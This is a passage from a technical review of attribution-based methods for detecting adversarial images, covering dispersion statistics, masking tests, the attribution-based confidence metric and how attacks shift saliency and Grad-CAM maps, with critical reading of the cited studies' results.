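The same model predicts a smaller difference for integrated gradients. If the margin grows linearly from 0 at the black baseline, the pixel's score is $(\sigma(m)-0.5)/m$, which is 0.099 at a margin of 5 and 0.249 at a margin of 0.2. The ratio falls from 21 to 2.5 because both images' paths from the baseline cross the steep part of the logistic curve.

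### High-confidence attacks

If dispersion mainly reflects closeness to the boundary, a detector that flags high dispersion should miss adversarial images with large margins. In the illustration, the adversarial image's score at a margin of 10 is less than a hundredth of the clean image's score, so the detector would be more likely to flag the clean image.

Earlier work had shown that other detectors did badly when the confidence of the adversarial images varied. Yang and colleagues concede that the IQR of the output layer's map "suffers from the same problem", but they give no figure. They drew the C&W confidence setting at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29 so that the adversarial images would have about the same distribution of confidence as the clean ones. Their measure of confidence, $-\log(1-p)$, is almost equal to the margin when there are two classes and the margin is large.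 The experiment therefore comes close to comparing clean and adversarial images with the same margins, and the boundary explanation predicts that the single-layer IQR would fail in such a comparison.

It doesn't prove that the attack leaves the network's use of the pixels unchanged. Removing a pixel hardly changes a probability close to 1, so a real change in the pixels' effects on the margin could go unnoticed. Leave-one-out scores for the margin would show whether there is such a change, since they don't flatten out in this way (the pixel in the illustration would score 1 in every row).

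### The multi-layer extension

Yang and colleagues looked for the missing signal in the earlier layers. A high-confidence adversarial image is almost identical to its original as a picture but belongs firmly to another class at the output, so the network's internal representation has to drift away from the original's somewhere in between. They expected neurons in the middle layers to retain some uncertainty. The method works as follows:

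1. Choose a set of neurons from several layers.
2. Mask one input value $i$, run the network, and record how much each chosen neuron $n$ changes, $f_n(x)-f_n(x_{(i)})$. One run supplies this number for all the neurons, so the additional layers require no additional runs.
3. Repeat this for every input value, which gives each neuron its own attribution map.
4. Reduce each map to its IQR. The image is now a list of numbers, one per neuron.
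5. Fit a logistic regression to the lists of known adversarial and clean images. It learns a weight for each neuron, which also compensates for the neurons' different scales, and returns a single value to compare with a threshold.

Because of the last step, the detector's performance depends on the attack used to make its training examples. For the varied-confidence test, Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 mixed-confidence adversarial images and their originals, once with C&W and once with PGD. They then tested it on different images at low, mixed and high confidence. For C&W, the low setting was 0 and the high setting was 50. For PGD, they varied the largest permitted change per value from 0.005 (low) to 0.03 (high). The last column gives the best AUC among three rival detectors, which also use hidden layers.

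| Attack | Confidence | AUC of ML-LOO | Share detected at 1% false positives | Best rival AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | low | 0.711 | 12% | 0.641 |
| C&W | mixed | 0.840 | 25% | 0.649 |
| C&W | high | 0.988 | 87% | 0.966 |
| PGD | low | 0.767 | 9% | 0.606 |
| PGD | mixed | 0.953 | 60% | 0.813 |
| PGD | high | 0.996 | 89% | 0.962 |

The detector detects nearly all of the high-confidence adversarial images. For mixed-confidence C&W, it reaches an AUC of 0.840 even though the adversarial and clean images have similar distributions of confidence. Closeness to the decision boundary cannot easily explain this result, so the dispersion in hidden layers probably carries some additional information about the attack.

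However, the detector does poorly on low-confidence images, even though the plain IQR works best on them. This is likely because the logistic regression gives each neuron one fixed weight. If an adversarial image's output map is more dispersed than a clean image's when the adversarial image is just past the boundary, but less dispersed when it is far beyond it, no single weight on that map suits both cases.

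The size of the disturbance may also have caused the pattern in the table. A higher C&W confidence setting requires more distortion, and PGD could change each value six times as much in the high-confidence images as in the low-confidence ones. Yang and colleagues did not test clean images with random noise of the same size, so part of the high detection rate may come from the disturbance itself rather than the misclassification.

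### Transfer from C&W to other attacks

Yang and colleagues also trained the detector on C&W images alone and tested it on five other attacks, again with the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The table compares these results with those of detectors trained and tested on the same attack.

| Attack tested | AUC, trained on the same attack | Detected at 1% false positives | AUC, trained on C&W | Detected at 1% false positives |
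|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.997 | 92% | 0.994 | 82% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 0.992 | 72% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 0.984 | 45% |
| PGD | 0.999 | 96% | 0.879 | 21% |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 82% | 0.796 | 4% |

For C&W itself the AUC was 0.995, with 86% of the images detected at 1% false positives.

Yang and colleagues conclude that different attacks may share common features, and the results suggest that one such feature is how close the image ends up to the decision boundary. Boundary Attack, DeepFool and JSMA produce images close to the boundary, as does C&W at its usual setting. FGSM and PGD don't stop when the label flips and may carry the image well past the boundary. The type of distance doesn't explain this split, since the detector transfers with hardly any loss between JSMA, which changes few pixels, and C&W, which changes many.

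At a false-positive rate of 5%, the transferred detector caught 14% of the FGSM images, while the other three detectors caught 17% to 22%. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' general statement that their method has a much higher detection rate at low false-positive rates.

Their published results for a 121-layer network on CIFAR-100 need particular caution because they are identical for two different groups of attacks (C&W, PGD and FGSM in one, and JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary Attack in the other). This is presumably a copying error, so the AUC of 0.958 and the 7% detection rate at 1% false positives listed for C&W may really belong to JSMA. The point that a high AUC can go with a low detection rate doesn't depend on these figures, because a network of the same design on CIFAR-10 gave an AUC of 0.977 for C&W but a detection rate of only 33% at 1% false positives.

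### Attacks that keep the dispersion low

Adversarial images do not always have dispersed maps. Yang and colleagues showed this by giving a C&W attacker full knowledge of their detector. They added a penalty to the attack that grows when the dispersion exceeds the detector's threshold, which they had set to flag 5% of clean images.

Against the simplest detector, which uses only the SD of the predicted class's map, the attacker evaded detection every time and still fooled the classifier for 93% of the images. The average $L_2$ distance from the original rose only from 0.31 to 0.43. In the two-class illustration, the attacker could do this just by pushing the image somewhat further past the boundary, where the scores shrink.

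The multi-layer detector was harder to evade. When it used the standard deviation (SD), the attacker fooled both classifier and detector for 52% of the images, at an average distance of 1.23. When it used the interquartile range (IQR), the share fell to 36%, at an average distance of 1.07. But the attack follows gradients, and the IQR is not differentiable, so Yang and colleagues had the attacker reduce the SD instead. An attack designed for the IQR might succeed more often.

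### Repetitions on other small networks

Al Bared and Nassar reimplemented the method in 2021 on a 26-layer CIFAR-10 network with about 309,000 parameters. They made one change to the definition, taking the absolute value of each leave-one-out difference before computing the IQR. They compared the IQR for the predicted class alone with the IQRs for all ten outputs and for about 3,800 neurons in the last 20 layers. With XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, the AUCs were:

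| Attack | Predicted class only | Ten outputs | About 3,800 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| DeepFool | 0.750 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 0.740 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| FGSM | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.838 |

The single IQR works well for C&W and only moderately for the other attacks. The PGD and FGSM results again fit the boundary explanation, but the DeepFool result does not, because DeepFool images, like C&W images, should lie just past the boundary. Failed attacks don't explain the gap between C&W and the others. Al Bared and Nassar apparently kept images that still had the correct label in the adversarial group, but in a sample batch C&W failed on 17% of the images, which is within the range for the other attacks (about 11% to 22%, averaged over three strengths). They did not report margins, so the low DeepFool figure remains unexplained. They are cautious about treating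 larger dispersion as a common effect of all attacks.

Adding neurons did not help every classifier either. With a random forest, another method based on decision trees, the AUC for C&W fell from 0.917 with the single IQR to 0.660 with the 3,800. Al Bared and Nassar used the default settings for these comparisons and say that tuning could improve the results considerably.

Another re-test found the opposite change on one of its two datasets. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, used PGD to attack LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST and a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They used input gradients instead of leave-one-out scores and looked for a threshold that would separate adversarial images from clean ones. In the table, precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, and recall is the true-positive rate.

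| Dataset | Statistic | Flag as adversarial if | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MAD | above 0.011 | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAD | below 0.75 | 99.6% | 93.5% |
| MNIST | coefficient of IQR | below 0.925 | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | coefficient of IQR | below 0.5 | 90.1% | 82.9% |

Adversarial maps typically had a larger MAD than clean maps on MNIST and a smaller one on CIFAR-10. Their coefficient of IQR was lower on both datasets. Bhusal and colleagues do not define this coefficient, but the name usually refers to the IQR divided by the sum of the first and third quartiles. This is a relative measure that stays the same if every score doubles, so it can fall while the MAD rises.

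The margin might explain the reversal. PGD may have pushed the CIFAR-10 images far past the boundary, where the probability is almost flat and its gradients are small, but left the MNIST images close to it. Bhusal and colleagues report neither the margins nor the strength of the attacks, so readers can't check this. The explanation also assumes that they took the gradient of the probability, since a logit doesn't flatten out in the same way. The two MAD thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 70, which suggests that the maps were on quite different scales to begin with. Because Bhusal and colleagues chose the thresholds after inspecting the dispersions, detection rates would probably be lower on new images.

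Using integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in dispersion between clean and adversarial maps. Yang and colleagues, who tested different attacks, found a weak but usable separation. Together, the re-tests support a threshold fitted to one combination of dataset, attack and attribution method, but not a general rule that adversarial maps are more dispersed.

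### ImageNet and vision transformers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the IQR or MAD comparison on ImageNet or with a vision transformer. Bhusal and colleagues call the approach unsuitable for images as large as ImageNet's, but they did not test this.

Leave-one-out is slow on large images. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet, would take 150,528 runs, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest masking only a random sample of pixels. Al Bared and Nassar instead masked segments, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. On CIFAR-10, a setting of 128 segments gave an AUC of 0.945 for C&W with the predicted class's IQR, about as good as masking every pixel. One of the coarsest segmentations they tried, which divided three sample images into 5, 7 and 12 pieces, still gave 0.797.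 The difference in dispersion evidently doesn't depend on fine detail in the map, so a test on larger images should be feasible.

The recent work on transformers uses statistics other than spread. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied three pre-trained vision transformers under six attacks and found that the regions receiving the most attention differed between adversarial and normal images. They trained a detector whose AUC exceeded 0.95 for each attack. Their finding is about where in the image the attention falls, not how much the scores vary.

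Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, come closer to a measure of distribution. They produce a signed map of image patches for a vision transformer, with one score $M_i$ per patch, and divide the total evidence for the explained class by the total evidence against it:

$$\mathrm{PNR}=\frac{\sum_i \max(0,M_i)}{\sum_i \max(0,-M_i)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tested this positive-to-negative ratio on photographs that each contain at least two classes of object. Every attack raised it, on average by 0.79 for C&W, 0.57 for PGD and 0.46 for MI-FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM with momentum. If an attack multiplied every score in a map by the same factor, the ratio would barely change, so the increase cannot come from the scaling effect in the logistic illustration. It could still come from the change of explained class.

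Su and Luo report AUCs of 0.842, 0.781 and 0.764 for the three attacks, an average of 0.796. They calculate these from the difference between an adversarial image's ratio and that of its clean original, but a detector in use would not have the original. The AUCs are also hard to reconcile with their description of the method. A clean image compared with itself always has a difference of 0. If the differences for PGD images are roughly normal, with the reported mean of 0.57 and standard deviation of 0.31, about 97% of them would be above 0. The AUC would then be about 0.97 instead of 0.781, so the clean group must have varied in some way that Su and Luo don't describe.

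## What happens when the highest-scored pixels are masked

The interquartile range leaves out the highest scores in a map, which are the ones that stand out in a heatmap. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, studied the highest-scored pixels by blacking them out and running the network again. They hypothesized that an adversarial image gets its wrong label from a relatively small number of high-scored pixels. If so, masking a few pixels should change the label of an adversarial image but not that of a clean one.

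### The masking test

The test uses integrated gradients and has four steps:

1. Compute the scores for the predicted class, with a baseline such as an all-black image.
2. Discard the pixels with zero or negative scores and sort the rest from highest to lowest.
3. Set the top fraction to their baseline value, which with a black baseline means making them black.
4. Run the network on the masked image. If the label stays the same, enlarge the fraction and repeat.

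This test masks the highest-scored pixels first, and the smallest masked fraction that changes the label measures how robust the prediction is. The test needs neither the true label nor examples of attacks, so Jha and colleagues propose using it to detect adversarial images by flagging those whose labels change when only a small fraction of pixels is masked. The table gives the share of images whose label changed.

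| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| C&W | 53% | 97% |

Among the clean images, 81% from MNIST and 67% from ImageNet kept their label after masking. Smaller masks changed fewer labels. With a 10% mask, 94% of the clean MNIST images kept their label, and with a 0.1% mask, 82% of the clean ImageNet images did.

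The gap between clean and adversarial images is large, but a detector that also flags a third of clean photographs would be of little use. If 10 of 1,000 ImageNet pictures were C&W images, it would flag nearly all 10 and about 327 clean ones, so only 3% of the flagged pictures would be adversarial.

Jha and colleagues are also unclear about what the mask percentages refer to. They define the mask as a fraction of all pixels, but their algorithm takes a fraction of the positively scored ones. Only the second reading is plausible for MNIST. Most of an MNIST image is black, and black pixels score zero with a black baseline, so masking 157 pixels (20% of 784) would often remove every positively scored pixel in the digit. It's hard to believe that 81% of clean images would have kept their label after that.

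On the second reading, the same percentage may remove more pixels from an adversarial image than from a clean one. FGSM and PGD can turn black background pixels slightly grey, and grey pixels can have positive scores. If a clean digit has 100 positively scored pixels and its adversarial version has 300, the top 20% is 20 pixels in one and 60 in the other. The additional 40 would probably come from the digit, because faint background pixels tend to score low. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) observed in *PASA* that positive integrated gradients scores covered more pixels in adversarial ImageNet pictures than in clean ones. Larger masks may therefore account for some of the gap in the table.

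### The monotonicity assumption

Jha and colleagues call a prediction robust only if the label stays the same whichever subset of the top pixels is masked. Twenty pixels have more than a million subsets, so the algorithm masks only the complete top fraction at each step. They justify this with a theorem that masking the complete set changes the label whenever masking some subset does. The theorem assumes a monotone model, in which masking another positively scored pixel can only weaken the prediction.

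Deep networks need not be monotone. Take two classes and two pixels, both with the value 1, and let the margin in favour of class A be

$$m = 1 - 2x_1 - 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2$$

The margin is 3, so the label is A, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel a score of 1. Masking either pixel alone lowers the margin to −1 and changes the label to B. Masking both leaves a margin of 1, so the label remains A. A test that masked both pixels at once would therefore miss the change and could make the prediction look more robust than it is. This doesn't invalidate the percentages in the table, which come from direct observation of masked images.

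### Patches

The evidence for the hypothesis is strongest for adversarial patches. Jha and colleagues placed three kinds of patch on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They then tested the pictures to which InceptionV3, a convolutional classifier, assigned the patch's label. The banana and toaster patches had a size of 25%, and the baseball patch measured 50×50 pixels.

| Patch | Successful attacks | Label changed with the top 0.4% masked | Images that kept the wrong label |
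|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 347 | 99.71% | 1 |
| Toaster | 376 | 98.14% | 7 |
| Baseball | 747 | 99.20% | 6 |

Most of the masked pixels were on the patch. In a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, the top 2% of pixels included the people on board in the clean image but not in the patched one. In a follow-up by the same group, *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) report that masking the banana patch on the yawl picture often brought back the correct label. A return to the correct label is better evidence than a change to any other label, because it suggests that the masked pixels had been overriding the rest of the picture.

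InceptionV3 normally takes images of 299×299 pixels, so the 0.4% that had to be masked is at most 358 pixels, or a seventh of the baseball patch. A random mask of the same size would cover only about 10 pixels of the patch and would presumably have much less effect.

Larger patches were harder to detect, which Jha and colleagues attribute to high scores being more concentrated in small patches. In a test with patch sizes from 25% to 40%, masking the highest-scored 0.4% of pixels changed "nearly 80%" of the labels, a figure that presumably refers to the larger patches.

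### Dense attacks and the missing control

FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W generally spread their changes over most of the image, so masking 0.4% of the pixels removes only a small part of the perturbation. The labels may have changed simply because the images were near the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the label.

Masking changes an image much more than these attacks do. Blackening 358 mid-grey pixels in a 299×299 colour image changes it by an $L_2$ distance of about 16, while an FGSM attack that shifts every value by 2 steps on the 0–255 scale changes it by about 4. On ImageNet, the differences between the attacks fit the boundary explanation, since DeepFool and C&W stop just past the boundary and their images changed label most often when masked. The MNIST results don't fit it, because C&W images were the least likely of the adversarial images to change label.

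Randomly altering an image, without using an attribution map, also changes the label more often for adversarial images than for clean ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each image. With the smallest alterations on MNIST, the label changed in 0.13% of the copies of correctly classified images, compared with 4.9% for FGSM adversarial images, 6.9% for JSMA and 10.4% for C&W. The rate for naturally misclassified images was 3.7%, so wrong labels tend to change easily even without an attack. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018) reports that randomly altering the network instead of the image also changes adversarial labels more often than clean ones.

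Not all adversarial images are so sensitive. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images and measured how much the logits changed. On MNIST, the logits changed more for adversarial images than for clean ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they changed less. The logits of strongly perturbed CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, which they attributed to the images' distance from the decision boundary. In the masking test, FGSM images on ImageNet changed label about equally often at all three perturbation strengths, although the strongest was five times the weakest. If the more strongly perturbed images were far past the boundary, closeness to it would not easily explain their label changes, and the choice of pixels may have mattered. Jha and colleagues do not report the margins that would settle this.

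The test needs a control that masks an equal number of random or low-scored pixels. Jha and colleagues report no such control, and neither do Raj, Jha and Jha (2019) in *Causal Neighborhood Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, a later version with the same results. Jha, Raj and colleagues assert that changing low-scored pixels will probably not change the label, but they present no test of this. For a fair comparison, the control mask should also match the $L_2$ size of the change, because integrated gradients with a black baseline tends to give bright pixels higher scores. Blackening the highest-scored pixels therefore alters an image more than blackening random ones, many of which are already black on MNIST.

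### Later masking experiments

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, set the 5% of pixels with the largest input gradients to zero. This lowered the success rate from 100% to 64% for DeepFool, 67% for C&W and 66% for DDN, another attack that limits the $L_2$ distance. They argue that an attack that follows the gradient changes pixels with larger gradients more, so the masked pixels are probably the ones it altered most. This argument doesn't apply to FGSM or the usual form of PGD, which use only the sign of the gradient. The paper also doesn't test a random mask for comparison, and *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (2022) describes how removing randomly chosen parts of a perturbation weakens an attack too.

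*Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques* (Kao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes the experiment closest to the missing control. It compares deleting random pixels inside the region that Grad-CAM highlights for the adversarial class with deleting random pixels anywhere in the image. It also tests Integrated Grad-CAM, which uses integrated gradients in place of ordinary ones. The table shows how often the correct label returned, averaged over seven attacks (C&W and two versions each of FGSM, PGD and BIM, an iterated FGSM).

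| Where the deleted pixels were | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 15 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the image | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| In the Grad-CAM region | 31% | 21% | 31% |
| In the Integrated Grad-CAM region | 31% | 25% | 32% |

Choosing the pixels by attribution made little difference. However, the experiment is an imperfect control for the 2019 test because Grad-CAM regions are coarse, a return to the correct label is a stricter criterion than any change of label, and Kao and colleagues do not say how many pixels they deleted in each condition. The ImageNet rates also appear to be based on only 23 to 29 images per attack, so small differences between them are not informative.

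The region did seem to matter when Kao and colleagues blurred pixels instead of deleting them. On ImageNet, blurring the Grad-CAM region restored the correct label in 49% of cases, against 21% for blurring the whole image. But blurring the whole image also removes detail from the object, so this comparison gives little evidence about which pixels made the attack succeed.

Masks that an optimiser fits to each image work much better. In the same study, such masks blended the adversarial image with a blurred copy to lower the adversarial class's probability, and restored the correct label in 91% of cases on MNIST, 67% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet. But Kao and colleagues had removed the penalty that keeps the masks small, so the result is not evidence that a few pixels cause the wrong label. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) reports an earlier experiment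 on 5,000 adversarial images, in which learned masks restored the network's original label 41% of the time.

### Concentration and dispersion

An adversarial map can be concentrated on a few pixels and still have more dispersed scores, as Yang and colleagues found. They measured dispersion by the interquartile range, which covers only the middle half of the scores, while the masking test deals with the extreme ones.

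The masking test doesn't measure concentration directly, however. Whether the label changes depends on how much evidence the masked pixels carry compared with the margin, as an invented linear example shows:

| | Clean image | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the predicted class | 10 | 10 |
| Evidence against it | −5 | −9.8 |
| Margin | 5 | 0.2 |
| Evidence in the top four pixels | 4 | 0.3 |
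| Margin after masking them | 1 | −0.1 |

Masking the four highest-scored pixels changes the label of the adversarial image but not that of the clean one, even though these pixels hold only 3% of the positive evidence in the adversarial image, compared with 40% in the clean one.

A direct measure of concentration would compare the share of the total positive score held by the top pixels in clean and adversarial images, but Jha and colleagues do not report it. Jha, Raj and colleagues plot the scores for ImageNet and find that a few pixels dominate, but they describe this as typical of any decision by a deep network, which would include correct ones. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), one reviewer doubted that a few pixels dominate at all, because integrated gradients maps of ImageNet pictures had not looked sparse to them.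 There is therefore good evidence that concentrated scores are a sign of adversarial patches, but little evidence that they are a sign of dense attacks.

### The attribution-based confidence metric

Jha, Raj and colleagues developed the masking test into a measure of how far to trust a prediction, the attribution-based confidence (ABC) metric. It masks pixels at random, with a preference for those to which the output seems most sensitive. If $A_j$ is the attribution score of pixel $j$ and $x_j$ its value, the probability of setting that pixel to black is

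$$P_j=\frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

The confidence is the share of the masked copies that keep the original label. If 90 of 100 copies keep it, the confidence is 0.9.

The ratio $A_j/x_j$ is meant to approximate the slope of the output at pixel $j$. For a linear model with a black baseline, it equals the slope. One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that integrated gradients is designed to give high scores to pixels whose slope has fallen to zero. In the earlier example of a one-pixel function that levels off at 1, the score at $x=2$ is 1 and the ratio is 0.5, but the slope is 0. Jha, Raj and colleagues treat this difference as an advantage, since the ratio is still nonzero at a pixel that the slope would miss.

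Dividing by $x_j$ can also make the metric favor pixels that affect the output less. Suppose a nearly black pixel has a value of 0.01 and a slope of 3, and a white pixel has a value of 1 and a slope of 2. The metric masks the dark pixel more often, although blackening it lowers the output by only 0.03, compared with 2 for the white pixel. In addition, the probabilities add up to 1, so if the algorithm draws each pixel independently, as its wording suggests, it masks only one pixel per copy on average. It's unclear how masking so few pixels could change many labels when the photograph is large.

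Confidence was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary MNIST images, but for only 19% of FashionMNIST images (clothing) and 26% of notMNIST images (letters), neither of which was in the digit classifier's training data. Low confidence is therefore not specific to attacks. Jha, Raj and colleagues show curves on which many adversarial images from FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W and the three patches have low confidence, but they give no AUC or detection rate for these attacks.

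They also compared attribution methods on the clothing and letter images. A fast approximation of SHAP did slightly better than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients. This suggests that the choice of pixels matters somewhat, at least for unfamiliar images, but the comparison did not include choosing pixels at random.

One NeurIPS reviewer was not convinced that the metric outperformed Platt scaling, an older method that corrects a network's confidence using held-out labelled data. Another warned that an attacker who accounted for the attribution map could make adversarial images that receive high confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) raises a related doubt about unusual inputs in a region where the prediction is stable, and recommends a separate safeguard for them. An adversarial image with a large margin might be one of these inputs.

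*Detecting Deepfake Videos using Attribution-Based Confidence Metric* (Fernandes, Raj and colleagues, 2020) later applied the ABC metric to fake videos rather than adversarial images. No study appears to have repeated either the masking test or the ABC metric on vision transformers, or compared them with random masks of the same size.

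## Which image regions are highlighted under different attacks

When an adversarial patch changes the label, the highest attribution scores lie mostly on the patch. Attacks that alter a few scattered pixels, or slightly alter the whole image, can change the highlighted region in other ways. Studies comparing these changes rely mainly on example pictures.

### Pixel Attack and PGD

Kotyan and Vargas attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the sparse Pixel Attack and the dense PGD attack. They computed attribution maps of each clean image and its adversarial version for the predicted, true and adversarial classes. They use "attention" to mean the region a map highlights, not the attention mechanism in transformers.

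Their saliency maps use the gradient of the class's probability $F(x)_c$. Each pixel $u$ has three colour values, and its score is the largest of the three gradients:

$$\mathrm{SM}_c(u)=\max_{k\in\{\text{red, green, blue}\}}\frac{\partial F(x)_c}{\partial x_{u,k}}$$

They computed the gradients by guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back through a neuron only if the neuron was active and the signal is positive. The resulting maps depend only weakly on the class being explained. They also drew Grad-CAM maps for the last convolutional layer. The table lists the differences they described between the adversarial image's maps and the clean image's.

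| Map | Explained class | Pixel Attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | predicted | shifts to the changed pixels | spreads out around the original region |
| Saliency | true | hardly changes | spreads out |
| Saliency | adversarial | changes clearly | spreads out |
| Grad-CAM | predicted | moves towards the changed pixels or away from them | stays in the same region |
| Grad-CAM | true | hardly changes | strongly distorted |
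| Grad-CAM | adversarial | changes clearly | comes to resemble the clean image's map for the true class |

These are visual judgements. For each kind of map, Kotyan and Vargas show three image pairs for Pixel Attack and two for PGD, all from one network. They don't explain how they chose the pairs, and they compute no measure of similarity. A single atypical pair could change most entries in the table.

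The two methods seem to give conflicting results for PGD, since the saliency map for the predicted class spreads out while the Grad-CAM map stays where it was. Differences in resolution may explain this. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet for CIFAR-10 usually has a grid of 8×8 or 4×4 cells, so each cell covers a square 4 or 8 pixels wide. If high scores scatter within such a square, the saliency map changes but the Grad-CAM map may not.

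The spreading under PGD may also have little to do with the wrong label. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise displaced most of the highest-scored pixels in gradient-based maps, and Kotyan and Vargas did not test random noise of the same size as the attack. Pixel Attack needs a different control because it can give a pixel any colour. The changed pixel often contrasts sharply with its neighbours, and some attribution methods respond to sharp contrast whatever the class. An experimenter could test for this by recolouring the same pixels just as strongly without changing the predicted label, then checking whether the map still shifts to them.

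Kotyan and Vargas partly attribute the contrast between the attacks to what the attacker knows. PGD is a white-box attack that uses the network's gradients, while Pixel Attack is a black-box attack that uses only its outputs. They suggest that white-box attacks leave the region of interest intact and manipulate the activations inside the network. But the two attacks also differ in how many pixels they change and by how much, and probably in how far past the decision boundary they push the image. Testing a sparse white-box attack such as JSMA, or a dense black-box attack such as Boundary Attack, would help separate these explanations.

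### Evidence added elsewhere and evidence reversed

An invented example shows how the two Grad-CAM patterns could arise. An image has three regions, with the object in the first, and the network chooses between classes A and B. A's margin over B is the sum of the regions' contributions, which can be positive or negative. The map for A shows the positive contributions, and the map for B shows the negative ones with their signs reversed.

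| Image | Evidence for A over B | Sum | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4, −1, −1 | 2 | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| After a sparse attack on the third region | 4, −1, −6 | −3 | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 6 |
| After a dense attack | −3, −1, 1 | −3 | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 1, 0 |

The sparse attack doesn't change the evidence from the object, but adds stronger evidence from the third region. The map for A stays the same, while the map for B gains a peak at the altered spot. The predicted-class map therefore shifts from the first region to the third, as in some of the Pixel Attack pictures.

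The dense attack turns the object's evidence for A into evidence for B, so the object disappears from the map for A and appears in the map for B. Because the predicted class also changes from A to B, the predicted-class map still peaks on the object, as in the PGD pictures. A map can therefore stay in place even when the evidence in the highlighted region has switched from one class to another.

The example also bears on an observation that Kotyan and Vargas found interesting. In some pictures, the map of one class retreated from a changed pixel while the map of another class concentrated on it. They infer that some of the network's learned features are complementary, so that focusing on one means losing the other. However, they define their maps with class probabilities, which add up to 1. If two classes share nearly all the probability, anything that raises one must lower the other by almost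 the same amount:

$$\frac{\partial F(x)_A}{\partial A^k_{uv}}\approx-\frac{\partial F(x)_B}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

where $A^k_{uv}$ is a value in one of the feature maps. The two Grad-CAM maps are then nearly exact negatives of each other. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero (a step that Kotyan and Vargas's formula omits), which leaves almost no region highlighted in both. The complementary pictures could therefore come from this arithmetic and not from anything the network has learned. Maps of the logits, which need not add up to a fixed total, would be a better test.

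### The conflicting saliency hypothesis

Kotyan and Vargas wanted to test Vargas and Su's 2020 hypothesis that an adversarial change creates conflicting saliency, which diverts the network to another part of the image. Vargas and Su had observed that the effect of a changed pixel spreads from layer to layer and either dies out or grows until it alters the label. They had also found that if changing one pixel fooled the network, changing a nearby pixel often did too, which suggests that the attack works on a small neighbourhood rather than one exact position.

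The Pixel Attack pictures are compatible with the hypothesis but don't confirm it. A map for the adversarial class is meant to highlight whatever supports that class, so it should highlight the pixels that produced the wrong label. The PGD pictures fit the hypothesis less well, because the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class stayed in the same region even though the network gave the wrong label. An attack can therefore succeed without shifting the highlighted region to another part of the image, at least at the resolution of Grad-CAM.

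### Signatures of particular attacks

Kotyan and Vargas concluded that each attack probably has its own way of distorting the maps. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, tested a related idea on thousands of images: whether a classifier could tell which algorithm had produced an adversarial image. It had to label each image as clean or as the product of one of five attacks: PGD, DeepFool, the $L_2$ version of C&W, an $L_\infty$ version of C&W, and a patch. On CIFAR-10 it was right 57.5% of the time when it received only the image, and 94.2% when it also received the exact perturbation.

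In practice nobody but the attacker has the exact perturbation, so Souri and colleagues estimated it:

1. A reconstruction network turns the adversarial image into an estimate of the clean one. Its training rewards estimates that resemble the clean image in their pixels and in the features of another network, and that the attacked classifier labels as it would the clean image.
2. Subtracting this estimate from the adversarial image leaves a residual, which approximates the perturbation.
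3. A ResNet with 18 layers receives the image together with the residual and names the attack.

They trained all the parts together. The table gives the percentage of each group that the system identified correctly. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel photographs.

| Images | CIFAR-10, image alone | CIFAR-10, with residual | Tiny ImageNet, image alone | Tiny ImageNet, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
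| Clean | 12.0 | 100 | 62.5 | 99.7 |
| PGD | 73.5 | 99.9 | 88.7 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 97.4 | 53.2 | 75.3 |
| C&W, $L_2$ | 73.4 | 96.6 | 28.0 | 66.3 |
| C&W, $L_\infty$ | 33.4 | 74.1 | 24.2 | 57.7 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 99.9 | 73.8 | 99.6 |
| All | 57.5 | 94.2 | 59.4 | 85.5 |

On Tiny ImageNet, using the exact perturbation would have given 95.7%, about ten percentage points more than the estimate did. Most of the difference comes from the two C&W attacks.

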